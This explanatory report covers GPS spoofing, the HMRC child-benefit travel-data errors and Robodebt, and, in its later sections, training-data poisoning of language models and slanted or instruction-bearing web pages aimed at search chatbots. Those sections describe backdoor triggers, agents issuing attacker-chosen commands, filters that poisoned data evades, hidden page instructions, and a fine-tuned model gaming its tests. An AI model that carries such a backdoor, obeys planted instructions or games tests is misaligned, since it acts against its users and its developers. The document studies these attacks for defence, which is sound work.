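Airliners already carry inertial systems, so for them the main costs are training and software changes. Light aircraft and most merchant ships don't carry inertial units accurate enough for hours of navigation, which cost far more than satellite receivers. A ship can instead estimate its position from its speed and compass heading. The Navigator's *WATCHOUT* (2025) describes a vessel that lost GPS in the Red Sea and relied on such an estimate. Hours later the crew mistook discoloured water for seaweed, and the ship hit coral at 11.3 knots, more than 40 nautical miles from its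 position on the chart display. Currents alone would hardly explain such a large error, so the last satellite position, from which the estimate started, may already have been false.

### Ground beacons

Radio beacons on the ground are closer than satellites, have much stronger signals and use other frequencies. Aircraft can use them to find their direction and distance from a station, and an instrument landing system can guide them to a runway. However, beacons cost money to maintain, and there are none in mid-ocean. In many places aviation authorities now keep only a minimum network, and flights that have to fall back on it are less efficient, according to IATA (2026).

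Crews also need practice with beacons. On 14 May 2026 an air ambulance crashed into a mountain near Ruidoso, New Mexico, killing all four people on board, after military jamming had disrupted its GPS. Three other aircraft lost GPS around the same time, and one needed extra help identifying a ground beacon, as Ryan reports in *NTSB* (2026). The ambulance's crew switched from a satellite approach to the instrument landing system. But the published procedure for that system requires a local air-pressure reading for the altimeter, and the airport's automated weather station was out of service. The ground beacons were a backup for GPS, but using them depended on other data that was also missing.

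The crew then reported seeing the airport and chose to land visually. This case involved jamming, not spoofing, and investigators have not determined the cause of the crash. A notice had warned pilots about the jamming. Retired airline pilot John Cox told ABC News that there must be "more to it" than lost GPS (*Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed*, 2026).

The British government wants the International Maritime Organization to approve eLoran, a network of powerful long-range ground transmitters, as a source for ships' navigation systems. RNTF, a foundation that campaigns for backups to GPS, reports this with approval in *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026). eLoran would help only where governments build and maintain the transmitters, and only on ships with a suitable receiver.

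### Signal authentication

A satellite can add a cryptographic code to its messages so that receivers can check they are genuine, as Galileo does in its free public signal. The satellite sends the code first and releases the key a little later, when a forger can no longer use it to make a convincing message. Ordinary civilian GPS signals have no such protection.

Authentication cannot stop jamming and only partly protects against spoofing. A receiver calculates its distance from a satellite using the signal's arrival time, so someone who rebroadcasts genuine signals with a delay can produce a false position even though every message passes authentication. The authentication codes are free to receive, but aircraft and ships need equipment that can use them, and approved aviation equipment often stays in service for decades. *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna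 Orientations* (2025) says that the cost of authentication and special antennas limits their use in light aircraft. Its cheaper alternative compares signal strengths as the antenna tilts. Real satellites are in different parts of the sky, so their signals should not all change in the same way.

### What regulators and airlines have changed

Most changes so far concern what crews know and do. The working group advises crews, for example, to set the aircraft clock to its internal source and keep inertial data separate from GPS. The FAA issued an updated guide to interference in March 2026, according to the training company FlightSafety. Airlines reroute some flights around affected areas, but in January 2026 IATA was still asking for an urgent solution to disruption on the day of a flight.

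*Boeing's Approach to Mitigating the Impacts of GNSS RFI* (Thomas, Murphy et al., 2026) describes software that Boeing has added to log the symptoms of interference and where they occurred. The logs should help engineers see which systems fail and how, but they do not protect the flight that receives a false position. In November 2026, GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* (2026) concluded that the FAA needed to do more to protect aviation communications from spoofing and jamming.

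Airliners with older receivers can still get false terrain warnings, and light aircraft often have no inertial system to expose a false position. Many merchant ships depend on officers to compare the chart display with radar, water depth and the view from the bridge. Crews are most likely to make these checks where they expect interference, but it is no longer confined to war zones. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes an incident on 29 January 2026 involving seven ships approaching the port of Long Beach.

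## Incomplete records in child benefit checks and Robodebt

Records with missing information can mislead even when nobody has tampered with them. In 2025 the UK tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), stopped child benefit for about 23,800 families whose travel records suggested they had left the country. Most were still eligible. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme assumed that welfare recipients had earned their annual income evenly over the year, and unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 of them. Both governments left recipients to supply the missing information.

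### The pilot

HMRC pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants must normally live in the UK, but after the first claim HMRC may not hear from a family again until the child turns 16. If the family emigrates without telling HMRC, its record goes out of date and payments can continue for years. Fraud and error cost about £270 million a year, or 2% of spending on the benefit, according to *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog.

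In 2021 HMRC began discussing using the Home Office's travel data to find these families. The data come mainly from passenger details that airlines and other operators submit before a journey, so they include people who booked but never left. The UK does not collect border data on departures, and its data on arrivals were not in the systems that the Home Office uses to share data. The Home Office advised HMRC not to determine anyone's residence from the travel data alone.

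In a pilot from March to December 2024, HMRC sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants, and the Home Office identified 4,262 who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. Experienced HMRC staff then checked Pay As You Earn (PAYE) tax records, which show whether a UK employer is still paying someone. This check removed 527 people from the list, and simpler checks removed another 79.

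HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 families and asked them for evidence that they lived in the UK. It found 61% ineligible and estimated that the pilot had prevented £15 million in incorrect payments. HMRC saw the result as support for suspending payments at the start of an enquiry, although it had suspended payments to 1,411 eligible families.

### The dropped check

When HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025, it moved the PAYE check to the end of the process, after the suspension. A ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit* says this was to streamline the process. HMRC told the National Audit Office that it moved the check because the experienced staff it had planned to use were not available in time, and it thought the check was too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them.

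Staff made this decision at a workshop, without a formal risk assessment. A cross-government board had approved the wider use of the data, but its job was to review the data sharing, not how HMRC treated claimants afterwards. HMRC did not tell the board about the change.

The Home Office's search also covered absences over the previous five years instead of 12 months. Nobody had planned this, and HMRC discovered it only after the expansion had begun. Over a longer period, the records are more likely to be missing a return journey.

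The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* reports that a mother in Belfast lost her child benefit after a short trip to Italy because she flew home through Dublin. There are no passport checks on the Irish land border, so the Home Office had no record of her return. The search covered only flights, so people who flew out and came back by ferry or train could also appear not to have returned. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes a family who never left because their child had a seizure at the departure gate. Some errors had no such explanation. The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* describes a father who flew out of and back into Heathrow in 2023. Two years later, HMRC told him it had no record of his return.

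HMRC says staff made each decision to suspend payments. But without the PAYE check, they had little information to compare with the travel record.

### What happened to the families

By 27 July 2026, HMRC had closed about 23,700 cases. It had confirmed that 14,400 families (61%) were eligible and found that 9,300 were not, according to a letter to Parliament from its chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026). In Northern Ireland, 744 of the 826 families it investigated were eligible.

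HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of October 2025. It then ran a simplified PAYE check on the open cases and used the results to restore 5,327 payments by mid-November. Other parents could confirm their eligibility by telephone without sending documents. HMRC apologised, backdated the payments and offered compensation to anyone who could show financial loss or distress. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 to 51 people, an average of about £63.

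HMRC's decision to suspend payments before asking any questions did more damage than dropping the check against PAYE records. The check later cleared 5,327 families, 37% of those who were eligible. Even if HMRC had run the check at the start, it would still have stopped payments to about 9,000 eligible families, because PAYE records do not cover people who are self-employed or have no job.

### Why most flags can be wrong

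Suppose that 200,000 families travel abroad, 1% of them have emigrated, and the records lack the return journeys of 2% of the others (these numbers are invented). A program flags every family with no recorded return:

| | Emigrated | Came home | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families | 2,000 | 198,000 | 200,000 |
| Flagged | 2,000 | 3,960 | 5,960 |
| Share of all flags | 34% | 66% | 100% |

About two thirds of the flags are wrong, although the records are complete for 98% of the families who came home. There are 99 of these families for every one that emigrated, so even a small error rate among them produces more flags than all the emigrants together. If *p* is the share of families that emigrated and *m* is the share of the others with a missing return, the share of flags that are wrong is:

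(1 − *p*)*m* ÷ [*p* + (1 − *p*)*m*]

For only a tenth of the flags to be wrong, the records could miss no more than about one return in 900.

HMRC's pilot was similar in size, though its sample included people who had not travelled. It found 2,245 ineligible claimants, or 1.1% of the sample. The travel data also flagged 1,938 people who were eligible or still had a job in the UK, about 1% of the rest of the sample. This error rate was half the rate in the example, but 46% of the flags HMRC investigated were still wrong.

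A second data source helps if its gaps differ from those in the first. If a check of pay records removed 40% of the false flags in the example and none of the correct ones, 2,376 false flags would remain, or 54% of all remaining flags. This would be an improvement, but it would not justify treating a flagged family as guilty.

### How Robodebt created debts

Australia's welfare agency calculated benefits from a person's income in each fortnight, while the tax office held annual figures. Under Robodebt, the government divided the annual income evenly over a period and compared the result with what the person had reported. It treated any difference as a possible overpayment.

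For example, a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and earns nothing for the remaining 13 fortnights of the year. She claims benefit only while she is out of work and correctly reports no income. The tax office also correctly records her annual income as A$26,000. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is A$1,000 each, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight of her claim.

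Suppose the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$150 (an invented rule). With an income of A$1,000 a fortnight, she would have been entitled to A$175. The program therefore calculates that she was overpaid A$425 in each of 13 fortnights, a total of A$5,525, although she owes nothing.

Every figure in the woman's record was accurate, but an annual total was not detailed enough for a fortnightly rule. Averaging gives the right answer only when income is steady, and many people claim benefits because their income varies. According to Austaxpolicy, more than 80% of recipients with variable income had periods when it differed from their average by over A$200 a fortnight. Averaging also tended to overstate people's income while they were on benefits, because people usually claim when they are earning less than normal.

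The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford warned about the method in 2017. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, he recalls thinking at the time that the government "can't possibly have done that".

### The Royal Commission and compensation

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with wide powers to obtain evidence, made 57 recommendations. Australian prime minister Albanese quoted the commission's verdict that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal" in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The preface to the commission's report, published in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), calls averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology".

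The Commission also found that officials had known of the problem. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that the law required the use of actual fortnightly income. A policy adviser there pointed out that a debt calculated from an average might be wrong. The proposal that went to the Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely stated that how income was assessed would not change. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), a Federal Court judgment, includes these extracts. Better data would not have corrected this failure, because the government had the warning and left it out of the proposal.

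The government recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 people before it stopped raising debts based on averages alone in November 2019. It later refunded or cancelled the debts. A first settlement in 2021 added A$112 million, but documents from the Royal Commission supported the stronger claim that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was.

In June 2026 Beach approved a further A$475 million in compensation. Eligible people who repaid money can take a fixed A$1,750, while those who repaid nothing can receive A$1,000 if they show the debt harmed them. People with larger losses can ask for an individual assessment. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed to the death.

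About 125,000 people registered, and the scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The wider package of welfare measures that included Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, and individually assessed ones from mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Someone who received a false debt in 2016 could therefore wait 12 years for full compensation.

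### The burden of proof

A missing record leaves a question open, such as whether a family came home. When the agency has to prove that the family left, the gap has no effect until someone investigates, but a family that has to prove it returned loses money until it does so, and permanently if it fails.

Before Robodebt, staff examined a person's file and used legal powers to ask employers for details before deciding whether a debt existed. Robodebt gave recipients an income figure that they had to disprove. Anyone who did not could automatically receive a debt and a 10% penalty, according to extracts from the Commission's report on Self-Employed Australia's website. In the earlier example, the penalty would raise the woman's false debt to A$6,077.50. By late 2016 the government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the law journal LSJ.

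HMRC also ended the benefit of people who did not reply. For trips to most European countries, it sent a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions and required documents such as bank statements and a letter from the child's school. HMRC could have found evidence of many parents' UK jobs in its own records instead. A family with two children loses about £360 at 2026 rates during an eight-week suspension. Even if HMRC repays the money later, the family does not have it when rent is due.

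A parent's failure to answer a letter is weak evidence that they have emigrated, because the letter can go astray and the parent can be ill or unable to understand a long form. There is still a reasonable argument for putting some of the burden on claimants, because they know where they live and have a duty to report changes. An emigrant who wants to keep the money has no reason to reply, so the agency could stop very few wrong payments if silence always protected a claim.

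Treating a missing reply as proof of emigration also makes the data look more accurate than they are. If a tenth of the 3,960 wrongly flagged families in the earlier example do not reply, the agency records 396 more emigrants, and its apparent success rate rises from 34% to 40%. HMRC's own 39% may include eligible families who never answered. It may also be too low, because some ineligible people could have kept their benefit with a telephone call.

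### Why it took so long to notice

About one in 480 families receiving child benefit wrongly lost it. Each saw a single letter and could easily take it for an isolated mistake. Nobody investigates harms such as a late rent payment, whereas a plane crash is investigated within hours.

HMRC also measured the wrong things. It counted ineligible claims and money saved, but had no target for how it treated eligible people. Calls from the affected families rose, although complaints about child benefit as a whole did not, and by mid-October HMRC knew it had to act. Yet it opened 5,240 enquiries in the week beginning 20 October, more than in any other week. It had opened about 2,000 by mid-September. If it had waited for those replies before opening more, it could have found the problem with less than a tenth of the eventual number of enquiries.

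HMRC's first figures on the outcome were also wrong. In January 2026 it said it had restored payments in about 17,000 cases, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*. In March it found errors in how it had recorded the results and lowered its count of eligible families to 13,700, according to Beyond The Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). The count has since risen as families have challenged decisions.

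Robodebt lasted more than four years. An appeals tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging as a basis for a debt, but the government kept using it in other cases.

### When data matching works

HMRC estimates that the 2025 checks saved £60 million, or about £6,500 for each ineligible family. Without such checks, a family that emigrated when its only child was four could collect almost £17,000 by the child's sixteenth birthday. HMRC argues that investigating a small group is less of a burden than asking every claimant to reconfirm their eligibility. This is persuasive, because even a ten-minute annual form would take 6.9 million families a total of 1.15 million hours a year.

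HMRC originally expected to save about £14 for every £1 it spent, far above the government's usual minimum of £3. Marks now expects savings over five years to fall short of the forecast of about £350 million. Even so, the case for using travel data is strong, as long as a match only starts an enquiry.

Matching also requires data that measure what the rule depends on. Robodebt used annual income, and even accurate annual figures could not show when a person had earned the money. Staff could still have used the tax data to decide whom to ask. Some people still had debts after staff recalculated them without averaging, so some of the discrepancies were real. Travel data are relevant to where someone lives, but HMRC needed to allow for known gaps, such as the Irish border.

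HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026, initially limiting them to 50 new families a week. It looks at PAYE records first, includes ferry and rail journeys, and leaves out people in Northern Ireland who travel to Ireland. Most importantly, it keeps paying for at least a month while it waits for a reply.

This delay costs little. Paying each of the 9,300 ineligible families for one more month would have cost HMRC about £1.1 million if they all had one child, or £1.8 million if they all had two. That is at most 3% of the £60 million it saved, and HMRC could have tried to recover the money.

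By late July it had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650. Nearly half of the closed cases involved ineligible claimants. The final share may be higher, because ineligible cases took longer to close in 2025. Many of the flags are still wrong, but an eligible family that replies in time now spends an hour or two on paperwork and no longer loses several weeks' income.

HMRC also wants to extend the period in which it looks for people who have left the UK. It promises safeguards, such as excluding absences from before a claim began and not investigating anyone twice for the same reason. It will need to take particular care with old journeys, because few parents keep boarding passes for years as proof that they returned.

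## Planted documents in the training data of language models

Undoing the effect of false text in a language model's training data requires retraining the model, whereas HMRC could restore a family's child benefit by correcting one record. In October 2025, researchers showed that about 250 planted documents could give a model a hidden fault, and that larger models were no better protected than small ones.

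### Text that anyone can write

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous amount of text, mostly from the public web. Developers then fine-tune it on a smaller and usually more carefully chosen set of examples, so that it follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests. Anthropic points out that the web text includes blogs and personal sites, so anyone can publish something that may end up in a model's training data.

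Nobody can read all of a language model's training data to check for planted documents before training. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review of security in health systems, calls screening by experts impractical and prohibitively expensive. A fairly small model might learn from 260 billion tokens, or roughly 195 billion words, which would take one person 6,500 years to read at 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year.

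A planted text still has to get into the collection. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chances for comments on public web pages. They posted nothing on real sites, but inserted test comments into copies of pages from Common Crawl, a web archive that many developers use. About 3.4% of pages had comments, 71.9% of the inserted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters for format, language and quality:

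0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

This is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in one large training collection. The filters check each page as a whole for bad writing or repetition, not for planted claims. The estimate may be too high, because some sites block automated comments in ways the researchers could not see, and other developers may filter differently. The same method showed that text in automated advertisements would probably not reach the training data.

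### Backdoors

A backdoor is behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as a rare phrase. For example, a model might summarise hospital letters correctly but leave out drug allergies whenever a letter names a certain clinic. Tests on letters that do not name the clinic would not reveal the fault. The backdoor is part of the model, unlike a planted page that a chatbot retrieves to answer a question.

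In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested a deliberately harmless backdoor. It was meant to make models write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. They could measure this effect without fine-tuning the models first.

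The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numerical settings that a model learns). At each size, they trained models on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, including 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random positions. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double that amount of text. They ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

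The researchers then gave each model 300 excerpts, with and without the trigger, and calculated the perplexity of its responses. Text with a perplexity of 50 is about as unpredictable as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. An increase of 50 made the writing noticeably worse. With 100 planted documents, the trigger did not work reliably in any model. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, although the largest had learned from over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

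The number of planted examples also mattered most in fine-tuning. The team trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how often the trigger worked.

The main limitation is that the pretraining experiments ended before the stage that turns a model into a chatbot, so they do not show whether the backdoor would have reached users. Producing gibberish is also simple to learn. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

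### Why the number matters more than the share

Earlier research assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, according to the AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*. A typical assumption was 0.1%. The table compares this share with 250 documents of 1,680 tokens each, the average length in the study.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share that 250 documents make up | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
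|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

Poisoning the largest of these models takes about as many documents as poisoning the smallest, because success depends on the number of planted documents rather than their share of the training data. If it depended on their share, the largest model would require about 22 times as many. A larger training collection also offers more places to plant documents.

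A likely reason is that the clean text contains nothing about the trigger. If a phrase appears only in planted documents, a million more ordinary pages give the model no evidence that anything but gibberish follows it. Training on each planted document shifts the model slightly in the same direction, and after enough of these shifts the backdoor works.

Anthropic argues that the finding is of limited use to attackers, whose main difficulty was always getting text into the training data, not writing enough of it. That is partly reassuring, but ordinary comment sections may provide enough access, based on Graf and colleagues' estimate. At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to plant 250 documents, which would be a lot of work for a person but is feasible with software.

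The share does matter for a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a fraction ε of the training text and measured the relative rise in perplexity, Δ, on clean text. It roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ *C*ε^*a*

The values of *C* and *a* depend on the model and how long it has trained. If *a* were 1, dividing the corrupted share by ten would also divide the damage by ten. Adding good text can therefore reduce this kind of general damage, even if it does not remove a backdoor with a rare trigger.

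Some hidden behaviours also depend on the share of training data that is planted. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, a post about fine-tuning experiments, reports that 2,000 planted examples among 3,000 clean ones were as effective as 4,000 among 6,000, which is the same ratio. The 250-document result therefore does not apply to all data poisoning.

### Medical misinformation

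False medical claims can do harm without a trigger. In a January 2025 study in Nature Medicine, Alber and colleagues simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular collection of training text, by replacing 0.001% of its tokens with AI-written medical misinformation. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reports that harmful answers increased by 4.8%.

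The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, which are question sets that developers use to compare models. NYU Langone, the New York hospital system where the neurosurgeon Eric Oermann led the research, describes this result as unexpected, but a test that covers many subjects can easily miss errors confined to one. As a hypothetical example, 5 of 1,000 exam questions might concern the subject of the false claims. Even if poisoning made the model get all five wrong, its score would fall by at most half a percentage point, which a developer could mistake for normal variation.

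The team also built a check that compares the claims in the model's answers with a knowledge graph, a stored network of medical facts such as which drug treats which disease. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Artsi and colleagues give its precision as 81.3%, so nearly one in five of its warnings was false.

The check's precision would probably be much lower in everyday use, for the same reason that most of HMRC's flags could be wrong. If half the answers in the simulation were harmful (an assumption), the check must have flagged about 21% of the harmless ones. Among 10,000 answers of which only 100 are harmful, it would raise about 2,200 warnings, 92 of them correct. That might be acceptable if a warning only adds a link to a medical source, but not if a doctor has to read every flagged answer.

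The knowledge graph can catch a false claim whether the model learned it from planted text or made it up. But the graph is itself reference data and can go out of date, so a check against it may reject a correct answer about a new drug or accept advice that doctors have since abandoned.

### When clean data make a backdoor stronger

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data in fine-tuning can strengthen the effect of bad data, which developers might hope to dilute. Their main experiment relied on an earlier finding that a model can pick up another model's habits from unrelated text, such as lists of numbers, if both started as copies of the same model.

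In one experiment, researchers told the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German words. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. The researchers then repeated the training with 100,000 extra lists, which the original model had written for users with other names or no name. The resulting model answered 72% of prompts from "Michael" in German and no other prompts in German. More training on the 5,000 lists alone did not have this effect.

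In the planted examples, the name always appears with the task of continuing a list, so either one could predict the German habit. Training tends to link the habit to the task, which does not come up in ordinary conversation. The clean examples contain the same task without the habit, so across both sets only the name predicts the habit.

Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple statistical model. For *p* planted and *n* clean examples, the strength of the habit when the name is present is:

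*L* = 1 ÷ [1 + *c*/*p* + *c*/(*a* + *qn*)]

Here *q* measures how closely the clean examples resemble the planted ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly training resists linking the habit to the task and to the name, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, 5,000 planted examples alone give a strength of 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76, while adding any number of unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03.

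In another experiment, the planted examples showed more worrying behaviour, with a model gaming the tests for its tasks after being told to do whatever passes. Developers sometimes add such an instruction so that the model won't learn to cheat without being asked. Under that instruction, 6.7% of the fine-tuned model's answers to unrelated questions were harmful or otherwise misaligned, compared with 4.3% before fine-tuning. When only 20% of the examples were planted and the rest were clean, the figure rose to 15.7% under that instruction but was only 4.5% under a normal one. Data can therefore pass safety screening and still misalign a model, making it act against its developers' intentions.

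When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean lists with general instructions and answers, the German habit did not appear at all, so the result does not mean that clean data are usually harmful. They also cite earlier work in which replacing a quarter of the data with clean examples almost eliminated a similar habit. Their experiments used small models and nearly all involved fine-tuning, so the effect in pretraining is unknown. But developers can no longer count on dilution, and testing one supplier's data on its own may miss a fault that appears after mixing.

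### Larger models and more dangerous behaviour

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a harmful backdoor survives the whole training process. The researchers planted documents in the pretraining text of three models, then used clean data to turn the models into AI agents that run commands on a computer. The planted documents were meant to make the agents run a command chosen by the attacker when a trigger was present.

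With 0.1% of the text planted, the attack worked on 13.1% of prompts for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% for the 1.7-billion model and 92.7% for the 4-billion model. These figures overstate how often the attack works on a single run, because the researchers ran each prompt 32 times and counted the attack as successful if the agent issued the command even once. With a different kind of trigger, the rate for the largest model was only 10.5%. Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and their average scores on general benchmarks stayed within one percentage point of a clean model's.

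A share of 0.1% was about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed to make models produce gibberish. In a single training run with 2,500 documents and the less effective trigger, the largest model issued the command on 1.4% of prompts. The studies differ too much for an exact comparison, but they suggest that 250 documents would not be enough for every behaviour.

The evidence on model size is mixed. Graf and colleagues planted text that favoured one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. Making this text 0.1% of the pretraining data shifted the preferences of models of every size by about 20 percentage points. After fine-tuning on clean data, 7.4 points of the shift remained in the smallest model (65 million parameters) and 2.6 in the largest (1.3 billion). A possible explanation is that fine-tuning changes how a model answers ordinary questions,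 including those about companies, but doesn't remove a backdoor because the trigger never appears in the fine-tuning data.

*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues) tested 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that larger ones learned harmful behaviour from poisoned data more quickly. This supports Hu and colleagues' result over a much wider range of model sizes.

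The most capable models are larger than the ones tested, and they go through stages of training that these experiments left out. Size alone probably will not protect them from a simple backdoor, since the number of documents needed stayed constant while model size increased more than twentyfold. It is much less clear how many documents it would take to train one of them to do something subtle, such as adding a different security flaw to each program it writes.

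### Filtering and provenance

If a few hundred planted documents are enough to affect a model, a filter has to catch nearly all of them. A filter that removed 95% of 5,000 planted documents, for example, would leave 250. False alarms do much less harm here than in targeting or benefit checks, because a developer with billions of pages can do without many good ones. Strict filtering is harder in languages with little text online, where planted text could also make up a larger share of the data.

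Filters also need a detectable feature to identify planted documents. Those in Hu and colleagues' most effective attack read like ordinary technical writing. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes poisoned data that survived 11 defences, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. Filtering failed even with exact knowledge of how the researchers had planted the data. Paraphrasing works better against crude attacks. Graf and colleagues found that it removed planted gibberish but preserved about two thirds of false claims, since a good paraphrase keeps the original meaning.

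Provenance helps even when planted text does not look suspicious. Graf and colleagues suggest separating comments from the main text of a page, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing copies of a page from different dates. These measures would make it much harder to plant text through comments, but they would do less against a false article on a site that the developer trusts. After an attack, provenance records also let a developer trace the planted documents to the models trained on them and find out which models need retraining.

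### Testing the finished model

A developer who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to find it by chance. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion two-word phrases, and a program that tried 1,000 a second would take 29 days to test them all. Testing every three-word phrase would take about 4,000 years. Draganov and colleagues therefore recommend methods that examine a model's internal workings, and audits after training.

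Asking a second model to check the first for backdoors may not help. All the documents in two well-known training collections, and 97% of those in a third, come from Common Crawl, so two companies' models could have learned the same backdoor from the same pages. This would be a common-cause failure.

More training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further clean pretraining gradually made it switch less often. But Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived three further stages of clean training, with little change between the first and the last. A developer who does not know the trigger cannot measure whether clean training has worked.

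Anthropic argues that defenders have an advantage because attackers must plant their documents first, and developers can then inspect both the data and the model. This is true if developers keep the data and have a test that can reveal the fault. Hu and colleagues think it is more practical to check an AI agent's actions before they happen. Whatever the trigger, the agent must issue the harmful command, and a separate program can block it or ask a person for approval. Such a check doesn't help when a model's summary leaves out a patient's allergy, because the doctor who relies on the summary takes the harmful action.

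## Slanted web pages and the answers of chatbots

Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so someone may be able to change their answers by publishing a page that the search finds, without planting text in the training data. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims from a pro-Russian network of websites in a third of their answers. A similar test the following month found a rate of 5%.

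### From a question to an answer

A chatbot with web search typically works in five steps:

1. The model decides whether to search or to answer from what it learned in training.
2. If it searches, it writes one or more queries. Research agents split a question into several, according to *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026).
3. A search engine returns a ranked list. In the test system of *The Synthetic Web* (2026), the model sees ten results, each with a title, a short excerpt (the snippet) and the site's domain.
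4. The model opens some of the pages, and the software adds their text to the conversation.
5. The model writes an answer from this material, often with links.

To rank pages, a search engine can count words that a page shares with the query. It can also turn both texts into lists of numbers, *q* and *d*, that represent their meaning, and calculate:

similarity = (*q* · *d*) ÷ (|*q*| |*d*|)

The result is close to 1 when the texts are about the same subject. But a page claiming that an army has captured a village and a page denying it can get almost the same score, because the formula measures relevance, not truth. Commercial search engines add other signals, such as links from other sites. The chatbot's model does not necessarily make up for the formula's weakness. Researchers at Berkeley found that chatbots gave too much weight to keywords and technical language and too little to signs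 of trustworthiness such as scientific references, according to The Guardian's *The chatbot optimisation game*.

An outsider can influence the last three steps without access to the model. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) tests several methods, including a fake institution with invented credentials and a snippet containing a claim that is missing from the page. Outsiders can also edit a page that already ranks well, such as a Wikipedia article. Marketing firms sell related services as generative engine optimisation (GEO), the successor to search engine optimisation.

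### Persuasion, false facts and hidden instructions

A persuasive page can mislead without making any false statements. A software company might publish an accurate list of ten accounting programs with its own in first place. Fact-checking would not catch this, so the useful remedy is to tell the reader who wrote the list. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* that commercial influence of this kind can enter a chatbot's answer without being disclosed.

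A false claim, such as an invented clinical trial, is easier to check if an independent source exists. A hidden instruction is text addressed to the model, such as an order to recommend a product, placed where browsers do not display it. Liu and colleagues, cited in *SearchInject* (2026), treat this as a conflict between the application's task and one that an outsider planted. Software can look for text that human visitors cannot see, and developers can train models not to obey commands in web pages, but neither defence would stop a page that makes false claims in its visible text.

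### The Pravda network

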